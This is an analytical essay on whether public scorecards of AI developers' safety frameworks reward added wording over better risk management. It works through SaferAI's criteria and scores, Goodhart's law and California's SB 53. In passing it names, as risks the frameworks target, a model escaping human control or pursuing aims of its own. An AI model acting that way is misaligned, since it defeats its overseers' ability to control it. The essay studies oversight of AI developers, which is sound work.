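# Do scorecards of AI developers' safety frameworks reward added clauses over better risk management?

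## Safety frameworks, the scorecards that grade them, and how a score is built

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Such risks include a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, running a cyberattack from start to finish, or escaping human control. Examples of these frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

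Since 2023, several outside groups have published scorecards that grade AI developers on a common set of criteria, such as whether a developer defines a risk tolerance. The complaint against these scorecards is that a company can raise its grade by adding a clause to its safety framework without changing how it handles the risk. The strength of this complaint depends on what the frameworks contain and how graders turn their text into scores.

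### What a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more have joined since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

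The fullest grading of these twelve comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), divides what a framework should contain into four parts. Risk identification covers the dangers a company looks for, how it would notice dangers nobody had listed, and the steps by which each danger would lead to harm. In risk analysis and evaluation, the company sets how much risk it will accept (its risk tolerance) and picks measurable thresholds to represent that amount. Risk treatment is the set of countermeasures: security against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse by customers, and evidence that the model is not itself working against its operators. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who oversees the decision-makers, and what the company discloses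 to the public.

Safety frameworks are built mainly around thresholds. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a framework as setting out when a system has reached a high-risk capability and which assessments and mitigations that triggers. SaferAI divides this rule into a Key Risk Indicator, which measures how dangerous the model has become, and a Key Control Indicator, which measures how good the safeguards are. When the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator has to meet a matching one, and a company that cannot manage this should stop.

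For example, OpenAI's policy, which METR excerpts at length, classes a model as "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering cycle with no human involved. For such a model, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model.

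Aviation and nuclear power built up their safety rules over decades, largely by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can do the same, since some of the harms could be irreversible and capabilities may improve faster than safeguards. That is one reason to write the rules down beforehand. They also mention competition. A company that has published its limits will find it harder to relax them unnoticed when a rival pulls ahead.

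METR records which elements each policy contains and gives no scores. All twelve policies include safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven deal with the security of model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run the model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, eight state conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. This inventory is useful, but it doesn't distinguish a policy that merely mentions an element from one backed by a working programme. For example, METR finds accountability in all twelve policies, while SaferAI, which grades roughly the same subject by degree under the name of governance, gives the median company 20%.

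### The scorecards

Outsiders have practical reasons to want frameworks graded by degree. Developers that sign the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act must give a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million if they violate it, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would legally count as a violation. A regulator, an investor or a business customer may therefore need to know what a framework commits its developer to. Stelling and colleagues also hope grades will influence developers. A bad public grade may embarrass a developer into improving, and once one company has made a commitment, its rivals cannot easily call it impractical.

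The oldest scorecard predates most of the frameworks. On 27 October 2023, just before its AI Safety Summit, the British government released a list of 42 recommended policies for frontier developers, and six companies published their own safety policies the same day. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, scored the companies' policies against the government's list. Fifteen researchers gave each company 2 points for each recommendation that its published policy met, 1 for a "maybe" and 0 for a failure, out of 84, and at least two people checked every score. Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75%, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%.

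Anthropic led partly because it was the only company that had published a policy on responsible scaling; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all lost points for lacking one. Every company met the recommendation to "conduct research to advance AI safety", and the reviewers suspected that the government had worded it too loosely to distinguish between them. They called their work a rapid review and invited others to improve on it.

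Later efforts took different approaches. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published a rubric of seven criteria in 2024 but did not apply it to any company. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the 2023 reviewers, runs AI Lab Watch, which covers developers' practices well beyond their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Its section on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators, but the institute's own panel assigns the grades.

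SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, and Chow (2024) reported in TIME that xAI had scored lowest. SaferAI rated companies again in July 2025 and extended its ratings to twelve companies in a paper by Stelling and colleagues, revised in March 2026. Its method is the easiest to examine because it publishes its criteria, weights and reasons.

### How SaferAI gets from a text to a percentage

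SaferAI grades frameworks against an ideal. In a 2025 proposal also associated with SaferAI, Campos and colleagues combined established risk management from aviation, nuclear power and banking with the practices emerging among AI developers. Stelling and colleagues turned that proposal into 65 criteria, which they call aspirational, and they expect low scores because the field is young. Anthropic's scores of 82% in 2023 and 34% in 2026 therefore don't show that the company got worse, in part because the earlier reviewers used a government's list of recommended policies, while the later standard draws on industries with decades of practice.

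The 65 criteria fall under the four parts described above, which SaferAI calls dimensions, and each dimension makes up a quarter of the total. Within a dimension, the criteria are nested in groups and weighted unevenly. In *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a Future of Life Institute sheet that reproduces SaferAI's July 2025 marks for one dimension, classifying known risks counts for 40% of risk identification, and covering the risks found in the literature counts for half of that. That single criterion is therefore worth 5% of a company's overall score (0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50). A company that improved its passage on known risks and rose from 25% to 50% on the criterion would gain a little over one point overall. More deeply nested criteria are worth less. For example, having people with suitable expertise on the internal team that searches for unknown dangers is worth about 1% of the total.

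A single clause adds little to a company's score. If all 65 criteria carried equal weight, each would add at most about 1.5 points, and only if the company went from zero to full marks on it. But the gains from several clauses add up, and most companies start near the bottom of the scale.

For each criterion, the graders have a checklist of elements that the framework should contain. They quote the relevant passages, give a score, explain it, and suggest how the company could improve. One researcher did the initial scoring for three dimensions, a second handled governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency across companies. Scoring twelve companies on 65 criteria took 780 judgements. The team wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions for these, about a little over 100 pages of source text.

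Graders use only those pages as evidence. SaferAI's 2024 ratings had drawn on all public documents, including research papers and system cards (the reports that developers issue with a new model). Stelling and colleagues excluded these other documents for three reasons. A framework is a standing commitment, whereas a system card may record something a company did once. Large companies publish more, so counting everything would favor them. System cards also vary too much in depth to compare. As an example, they note that Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, an unrestricted search for unexpected dangers, in 2022. If the current framework does not mention the practice, a grader cannot tell whether Anthropic still does it, and so gives no credit.

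The scale has seven steps: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. It is finer at the ends to separate silence from a bare mention. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the matter, 10% for barely acknowledging it, 25% for addressing it in part, 50% for a structured treatment with important gaps and 75% for substantial detail. Discretionary language lowers the score, so "we may consider" earns less than "we will". For some criteria, the graders accept either of two approaches and count the better one. For example, a company that commits to rigorous outside evaluation can earn full marks even if it promises little in-house evaluation.

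### One criterion from start to finish

Criterion 2.1.1.1 is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, at least in qualitative terms, for all the risks it covers. According to the checklist, the framework should clearly and explicitly state the maximum risk the company will accept in each domain. It may do so in numbers, such as economic damage for cyberattacks or deaths for biological weapons, or by describing a scenario.

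Meta scored highest, at 75%. In the version that Stelling and colleagues read, its framework lists the "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" in each domain, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. xAI was more exact, giving a figure of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. It got only 50% because it set no tolerance for loss of control, and the criterion requires one for every risk. Google DeepMind got 10%. Its thresholds refer to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term, and it expressly declined to set a criterion for acceptable risk from misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims of its own).

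Meta's 75% is combined with lower marks to produce its overall score. The neighbouring criterion requires a tolerance that combines severity with probability, and Meta gets 10% for saying it hopes its framework will encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. Another group of criteria covers how the company arrived at its tolerance, for instance whether it sought outside guidance, and almost every company scores 0% on those. Meta's combined mark for setting a tolerance is 22%, which was still the highest of the twelve companies. Marks for thresholds raise Meta to 27% for risk analysis and evaluation as a whole, and lower results elsewhere reduce its overall score to 21%.

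Such a mark is easy to misread, partly because of SaferAI's own wording. Its scale describes 50% as "evidence of partial implementation", 75% as implementation that "appears thorough", and 90% as implementation that appears "complete, robust, and mature". Yet nobody at SaferAI checked whether Meta had implemented anything, and the authors caution that they look for the presence of commitments rather than their quality. Meta's 75% means only that a reader can find a described outcome in the document for each domain. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (July 2025) told readers that 100% on the same scale meant measures "implemented in an exemplary fashion", which is a fair paraphrase of the label, but the evidence behind the scores doesn't show implementation.

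The word "implementation" may be left over from SaferAI's first rating system. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post about that system, presented it as a way to assess developers' "implementation" of adequate risk management, with grades out of 5. The graders then also read system cards and research papers, which contain some record of what companies had done. SaferAI later narrowed its evidence to frameworks, so the grades no longer drew on the record that had supported the word.

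### The scores

These are the overall results in the March 2026 version of the paper, with the four dimensions that produce them.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
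| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

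No company reaches 50% in any dimension. Companies with similar totals can have quite different frameworks. Microsoft and xAI are two points apart overall, but xAI scores three times as high as Microsoft on identifying risks and less than a fifth as high on treating them. G42 ranks third, with a disclosure that SaferAI helped write its framework.

The peer ceiling in the bottom row is the score of an imagined framework that combines the best provision any of the twelve companies has published on each criterion. Stelling and colleagues use it to argue that better scores are within reach, because a company could get to 51%, almost three times the median, by copying what its competitors have already written. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries offer ready precedents.

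The 28% ceiling in that row for risk analysis and evaluation looks wrong. It equals OpenAI's own score, which by the definition is possible only if no company beat OpenAI on any criterion in the dimension, and several did. On security thresholds, for example, G42 has 90% and OpenAI 10%. The true ceiling for the dimension must be higher than 28%, and since the overall ceiling is the average of the four dimension ceilings, 51% is too low as well. The paper takes the low ceiling as a sign that the industry lacks robust approaches to analysing risk. The 28% figure doesn't support that reading, though the paper's other findings may, such as the finding that no company states how probable a catastrophe it would accept. The paper's text also differs from the table in a few places. For example, it gives Meta 30% for the same dimension, but only the table's 27% fits Meta's total.

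The scores have changed little over time, at least where the method stayed the same. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gave the July 2025 results as 35% for Anthropic and 22% for Meta, each within a point of the later table. MLex also reported that Meta had risen from 14% the year before. Between those two results, the graders switched from assessing all public documents to assessing frameworks alone, so some of Meta's rise may be due to the change in grading rather than to anything Meta did.

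SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the March table was out of date by then. Google DeepMind and Meta had issued new versions of their frameworks in April 2026. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The company released version 3 in February 2026, after SaferAI had closed its assessment, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

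The 34% score cannot be assumed to apply to version 3, because Anthropic changed parts of the framework that SaferAI grades. Version 2.2 earned 50%, the joint best result, for its commitment to pause when safeguards fall short, and the Future of Life Institute describes version 3.0 as a "walk-back" of that commitment. However, version 3.4 has chapters on published risk reports and their review by outsiders, and SaferAI's criteria reward transparency and outside checks. Anthropic also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose March 2026 edition defines large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage. SaferAI left that document out of its March scores because it judged the Responsible Scaling Policy more comprehensive. If its graders had counted the newer edition, they would have had more to credit under risk tolerance, with no change in how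 Anthropic runs its models.

The Institute's panel did grade the newer texts, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 and guided by SaferAI's indicators. It gave Anthropic a B- for its frameworks, the highest mark in that domain, ahead of OpenAI (C+), Google DeepMind (C), Meta (C-) and xAI (D).

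## The case that scorecards reward adding clauses

A regulator or customer can learn about a company's risk management from its framework's score only if companies with better frameworks also tend to manage risk better. The argument against scorecards is that they weaken this link by rewarding high scores. A company that cares about its score has a reason to improve its document even if it improves nothing else, and the document is usually easier to change than the way the company manages risk.

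### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Strathern (1997) with the better-known wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes the target. The paper also tells the story of a rat-extermination programme in French-colonial Hanoi that paid a bounty for each tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed and produce more tails, so a tail was no longer good evidence of a dead rat.

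Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. They write G for a regulator's goal and M for the measure it uses instead. For a scorecard, G is how well a company manages risk and M is its score.

In the regressional variant, M equals G plus some noise. Choosing the highest M partly selects for noise, so the winner is probably not as good as its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest recruit is unlikely to be the best player. Every imperfect score has this problem, which is one reason not to make much of Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI in SaferAI's table. But it gives little support to the charge that scorecards reward added clauses, because it happens even if no company has tried to influence its score.

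In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, a measure tracks the goal over the observed range but stops tracking it further out. SaferAI's scores run from 8% to 34%. Within that range, a higher score may well go with better practice, since a company that says almost nothing about a risk is probably doing little about it. No framework has yet scored 80%. One that did could come from a company with an excellent safety programme or from one with excellent drafters, and we can't infer from today's scores which is more likely.

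The causal variant of Goodhart's law includes what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, where the regulator sets the metric directly without changing the goal. They compare it to a teacher who changes pupils' grades. The closest case among the scorecards is SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, though G42 may have changed its practices as well as its text.

The adversarial variant fits the charge best, because it involves a second party with its own aims. One form is the cobra effect, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The regulator rewards M, so the other party now wants M in addition to whatever it wanted before. It then looks for a cause of M that the regulator had ignored or assumed to be constant. For a safety framework, that cause is drafting effort. A grader who reads a framework as a description of practice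 assumes that companies with similar practices have put similar effort into describing them.

Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more others try to corrupt it. In their version, the party being judged acts first, knowing how the regulator will choose later. For example, if a government department bought only from developers that scored above 30%, companies would write their safety frameworks with that threshold in mind before the department chose among them.

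### A company with two tasks

The economics of this problem comes largely from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests covered. Some teachers might also cheat, as a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina did in 1989 when she gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

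In the main version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent divides effort among several tasks and, apart from pay, cares only about the total effort. The employer sees imperfect signals of that effort and bases pay on them. Raising the pay for one task draws effort away from the others. The best contract can therefore be a fixed wage, with no bonus even for work the employer can measure well. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding any other task that competes with it for the agent's effort. The counterpart for safety frameworks would be to describe them without scoring them, as METR does.

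A much simpler version with invented numbers illustrates the charge. Suppose a company has ten staff-weeks to spend on safety. A week spent on practice, such as testing models or securing their weights, makes the company 1 point safer but doesn't affect its score, because the graders read only its safety framework. A week spent on the framework's text adds 4 points to the score and nothing to the company's safety.

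If the company values a point of safety at v and a point of score at r, a week of practice is worth v to it and a week of text is worth 4r. It will therefore choose text whenever r is more than a quarter of v. Even a company that values a point of safety three times as much as a point of score would spend all ten weeks writing. If each extra week brought less than the one before, the company would split its time, but a larger reward for the score would still move weeks from practice to text.

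In an example with five such companies, nobody rewards the score at first, so each company writes down what it does and its score equals its safety. Then customers begin asking about scores. Companies A and C want the business enough to spend their ten weeks adding to their documents, while B, D and E spend theirs improving their safety practices and leave their documents unchanged.

| Company | Safety before | Score before | Ten weeks spent on | Safety after | Score after |
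|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | Text | 10 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 20 | Practice | 30 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 30 | Text | 30 | 70 |
| D | 40 | 40 | Practice | 50 | 40 |
| E | 50 | 50 | Practice | 60 | 50 |

The reward lowers the correlation between safety and score from 1 to roughly zero (−0.06). C then has the highest score, although D and E are much safer. A, the least safe of the five, ties with E, the safest.

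This result depends heavily on which companies respond. If all five had spent their time on text, every score would have risen by 40 points and the ranking would still have been correct. If only D and E had done so, the correlation would have fallen to about 0.85. The correlation weakens when companies respond unequally, especially when the weaker ones respond most. There is some reason to expect that pattern, since a company that puts a low value on safety needs a smaller reward to favor working on text.

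The scorecard in this example also does some harm. The five companies' average safety is 36 points, but it would have been 40 if A and C had spent their ten weeks on practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this a strong Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure too far damages the goal. In the weak form, the extra optimization is merely useless. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by extreme amounts. Their proof concerns optimization that continues without limit, so it does not apply directly to a score that stops at 100%, but the distinction is still useful.

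Whether scorecards cause the strong form, in which practice gets worse, depends on whether drafting the framework and managing risk take the same people's time. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the problem shrinks when an employer can give the two tasks to different workers. In a large AI company, lawyers and policy staff probably do much of the drafting, and hiring another lawyer doesn't take an engineer away from testing. In that case the scores become less informative without making practice worse. They could still do harm indirectly if a regulator saw a good score and looked no further.

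### What copying would be worth

SaferAI's published results make it possible to estimate how many points a company could gain from text alone. Google DeepMind is a good example because its scores are so uneven. It has 22% for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, 27% for risk treatment and only 11% for governance. These average about 20%. The peer ceiling for governance is 75%. The rest is arithmetic on SaferAI's table, and SaferAI does not make this calculation itself:

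(22 + 21 + 27 + 75) ÷ 4 = 36.25

If Google DeepMind reached the ceiling for governance, it would rise from fifth place to first, above Anthropic's overall score of 34%, with no change in the other three dimensions. A governance score of about 67% would bring it level with Anthropic overall. Matching Anthropic's 49% for governance would give it roughly 30% overall and third place.

Other companies' frameworks already include the provisions this would require, and Google DeepMind could adapt much of their wording. G42's framework has a management committee for AI risk and promises annual external audits. OpenAI's describes a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee that can review management's decisions, and it lets the board reverse them. Microsoft's makes designated executives responsible for risks, and Anthropic's lets staff report breaches anonymously.

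Some of the new text might only describe what the company already has. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils with a role in governance. Version 3.0, which SaferAI graded, replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues lowered its mark for advice and challenge. The edit doesn't show that the councils had stopped meeting. Restoring the names could regain some of the lost marks without changing anything the company does.

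The higher score would be undeserved only if Google DeepMind did not honour the new provisions. If it appointed a risk officer who could delay a release and let outside auditors in every year, it would be better governed. The calculation shows how much copying the provisions would raise the score, but not whether a company would copy them without carrying them out.

The size of the reward also depends on SaferAI's decision to average the four dimensions. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for a standard governing high-risk AI systems, would not allow strength in one dimension to make up for weakness in another. If SaferAI used each company's lowest dimension as its overall score, the same copying would still raise Google DeepMind from 11% to 21%, but the company would be level with Anthropic and behind OpenAI's 28% instead of in first place. The proposal also ties every score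 to logs and other evidence that outsiders can verify, which addresses the charge more directly.

### What the graders concede

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI concede that their criteria test whether a framework describes a process, and that a company could satisfy them with a process that is badly calibrated, too permissive or ineffective. For instance, a company could set a capability threshold so high that a dangerous model reached the public without crossing it, or promise outside audits and hire auditors who lacked expertise or independence. SaferAI's method cannot detect either problem, because doing so would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

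The method is slightly better than this concession suggests. A company that adds one vague sentence will usually get only 10% or 25% for it, and high marks require careful drafting. But general statements earn generous marks on some criteria. SaferAI gave xAI 50% on "tone from the top", its criterion for leadership's commitment to managing risk, partly because xAI wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models", which any company could write.

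Stelling and colleagues, who grade the frameworks, concede that public assessment "may also incentivize strong commitments made primarily for reputational benefit". They add that, without independent audits, outsiders can't distinguish a company with good practices and a thin document from one with a detailed document and poor follow-through.

Elsewhere in the paper they are more hopeful, writing that safety could improve substantially if the typical company closed the gap between its score and the peer ceiling, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt this assumption. Even if the correlation holds for existing frameworks, it may not hold for frameworks that companies write to reach the ceiling.

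Few people other than the graders seem to have argued in print that AI safety scorecards reward added clauses. The closest statement is about audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for outside auditors with access to confidential information, warns that auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise", and calls for audit criteria that are protected against gaming. Its many listed authors include Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, who also worked on SaferAI's scorecard, although the paper says that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim. A company can use SaferAI's published checklist and suggestions to find real gaps in its risk management or just to add wording that raises its score.

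Other complaints are less directly about adding clauses. *AI Deployment Authorisation* calls metric gaming a central vulnerability of existing AI safety regimes, but its examples are benchmarks and fairness tests. Critics of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, have raised similar worries. When Zach Stein-Perlman announced a new version of AI Lab Watch in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he admitted, "I don't feel great about the numbers", and he saw the site mostly as a collection of information. He doubted how much the numbers mean but did not accuse companies of writing to raise their scores.

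### What the charge needs

The charge holds in practice only if companies care about their scores, and the graders want them to. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) hope their rubric will "promote a race to the top". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the purpose of its index was "to provide incentives for companies to improve", according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. He hoped executives would treat the index the way universities treat the U.S. News rankings.

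There is little evidence that companies do care. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies in one edition of the institute's index answered its survey, but answering a survey takes little commitment. Stelling and colleagues say that research suggests developers often respond to public evaluation, and they cite four works. Judging by their titles, none of the four is about AI developers. Two seem to be about corporate responsibility and recruitment, one about the naming and shaming of corporate offenders, and one about contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian schoolchildren, which is presumably an error in the reference list.

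Some evidence points the other way. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that the largest AI companies have weakened key safety commitments, despite several rounds of public grading. Defenders of the charge could reply that companies drop the burdensome commitments and keep the easy ones. But Google DeepMind's removal of its councils' names doesn't fit that reply very well. The removal lost the company marks and presumably relieved it of little burden, and a company writing mainly for SaferAI would have left the names in.

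The case also depends on commitments being easier to write than to carry out. They usually are, since promising an annual audit takes much less work than going through one. Stelling and colleagues found that a company outside the five leading developers scored best on 24 of their 65 criteria. They suggest that the leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or that companies further from the frontier may face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes an ambitious document easier to publish.

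Firm commitments can be expensive to keep, however. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its framework in February 2026. Under the old version, Anthropic had an incentive not to find that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because that finding would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. This argument served Anthropic's interests, since it was loosening its own rules. If the argument is right, though, a scorecard that rewards firm pause commitments may also encourage companies to keep a pause clause but avoid admitting that its conditions have been met.

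Finally, the charge holds only if graders cannot tell an honoured clause from an empty one. SaferAI's graders cannot, because they read only the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's panel also has other public material and the survey answers, so the charge applies less to its index. Some clauses are also easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company publishes a risk report by the date it promised, but only insiders are likely to know whether an internal committee challenges management's decisions as promised. Many of the governance provisions behind the 75% ceiling are promises about internal committees, officers and reporting lines, so outsiders would have trouble catching empty promises in governance, the dimension in which companies could gain the most by copying.

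## The case for grading what a framework says

Defenders of grading documents start from the point that nobody can check whether a company kept a commitment until the company has written it down. Stelling and colleagues, who produced SaferAI's scorecard, argue that a framework lets staff, regulators and the public examine a company's plans before a danger arises. A company that never states how much risk it will accept still accepts some, and outsiders have to guess how much from its safeguards. When xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, Stelling and colleagues could call this a broken commitment only because xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

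Defenders also value documents because any developer can write a twenty-page policy, while few can publish research at Google's rate.

### Why SaferAI reads only frameworks

Stelling and colleagues describe SaferAI's decision to leave out system cards and research papers as a choice of rigour over scope.

The choice affects the rankings. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the broader AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta makes more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, whereas Google DeepMind uses more discretionary language. They regard the scorecards as complementary because each measures something different. That is reasonable, but a customer can't tell from SaferAI's figures alone which company is safer.

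SaferAI also meant to put large and small companies on equal terms, but the terms are not fully equal, because a large company can afford better drafters and any company can avoid a grade by publishing no framework. Six companies that made the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI, had published none when SaferAI wrote its paper, so they do not appear in its table. Cohere published a thin framework and got 8%, the lowest score in the table.

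Another of SaferAI's reasons, that system cards are too uneven to compare, may weaken with time. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a report with each new model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took to fulfil their frameworks. If these reports turn out to be comparable, SaferAI will have less reason to ignore them.

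### Safeguards against empty clauses

SaferAI's first protection against empty clauses is to give credit by degree. Its marks for external audit show how this works.

| Company | What it commits to on outside review | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Annual external audits of compliance with its framework | 90% |
| Anthropic | Roughly annual outside reviews, limited to whether it followed procedure | 75% |
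| OpenAI | Outside checks of security controls and safeguards, but not of compliance with its framework | 50% |
| Cohere | Independent attempts to break into its systems | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Possible use of outside experts | 10% |

A checklist that recorded only whether a company mentions outside review would give all seven the same score. To match G42's 90%, a company has to promise a yearly compliance audit, and somebody could later find that it broke that promise. But G42 would score 90% whether or not any audit had taken place.

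The second protection is that discretionary language earns a lower mark. Anthropic and G42 each get 90% on sharing information with governments and other developers because they specify what they will share and with whom. Half of the twelve companies get 25% or less, partly because they write "may" or "aim to".

SaferAI's graders apply this rule unevenly. They gave Google DeepMind 75%, the highest mark of any company, for monitoring whether its safeguards still work. They based the mark on a passage saying that safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Under the rule, they should have deducted more for "may" and "if deemed necessary".

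As a third protection, SaferAI publishes its reasoning for all 780 judgements, so readers can find such a mark. Stelling and colleagues admit that the line between 25% and 50% is not always sharp and that reasonable graders might disagree. They reviewed one another's scores until few disagreements remained, but this doesn't show that an independent team would reach the same scores. Still, a company or critic who thinks a mark is wrong can identify the sentence in dispute.

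### What one company's clause shows the others

A commitment by one company can make it harder for rivals to call that commitment impractical, as testing schedules show. Anthropic scores 100% for stating how often it will test its models, both by the calendar and by growth in computing power. Naver scores 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies score 10% or less, and they would now find it hard to argue that a developer cannot set a schedule in advance.

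This argument works better for some clauses than for others. A published clause shows that a company was willing to write it, but not that the company could carry it out. Stelling and colleagues accept that a practice that works for one developer may not work for another. They think the main obstacle in governance may be reluctance, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. In risk analysis, the methods may not exist yet, so companies would have nothing to copy. The argument also doesn't apply where no company has adopted a practice. For example, all twelve score 0% on letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

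Grading the text also lets readers compare frameworks over time. SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed, so that a lower score points to a change in the framework rather than in the grading. For instance, an early version of OpenAI's framework set up a dedicated workstream to find new categories of risk. No company now scores above 10% for committing to look for unknown risks, and someone who read only OpenAI's current framework would not know that the company had once promised more. SaferAI also used its criteria to identify weaker wording in revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind.

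A fixed method cannot show why a company changed its text. The company may have relaxed its practice, learned that the old rule was poor, or just shortened the document. Stelling and colleagues therefore want companies to publish their reasons, as Anthropic did at length for version 3 of its policy. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish any materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

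### When a clause becomes a legal duty

SB 53 also gives the defenders their best answer to the claim that adding clauses commits a developer to little. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The law also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

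Liability makes a clause most expensive for a company that doesn't mean to honour it. Without liability, such a company loses only the time it takes to draft the clause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that promising an annual audit would improve a company's score by enough to be worth $30,000, and that the state has a 5% chance of proving a missed audit and would then win the full $1 million. A company that plans to skip the audit expects to lose $50,000 (0.05 × $1,000,000), so it is better off leaving the clause out. A company with only a one-in-ten chance of missing the audit expects to lose $5,000, so it gains by including the clause. An outsider could then treat the clause as some evidence that the company intends to do the audit.

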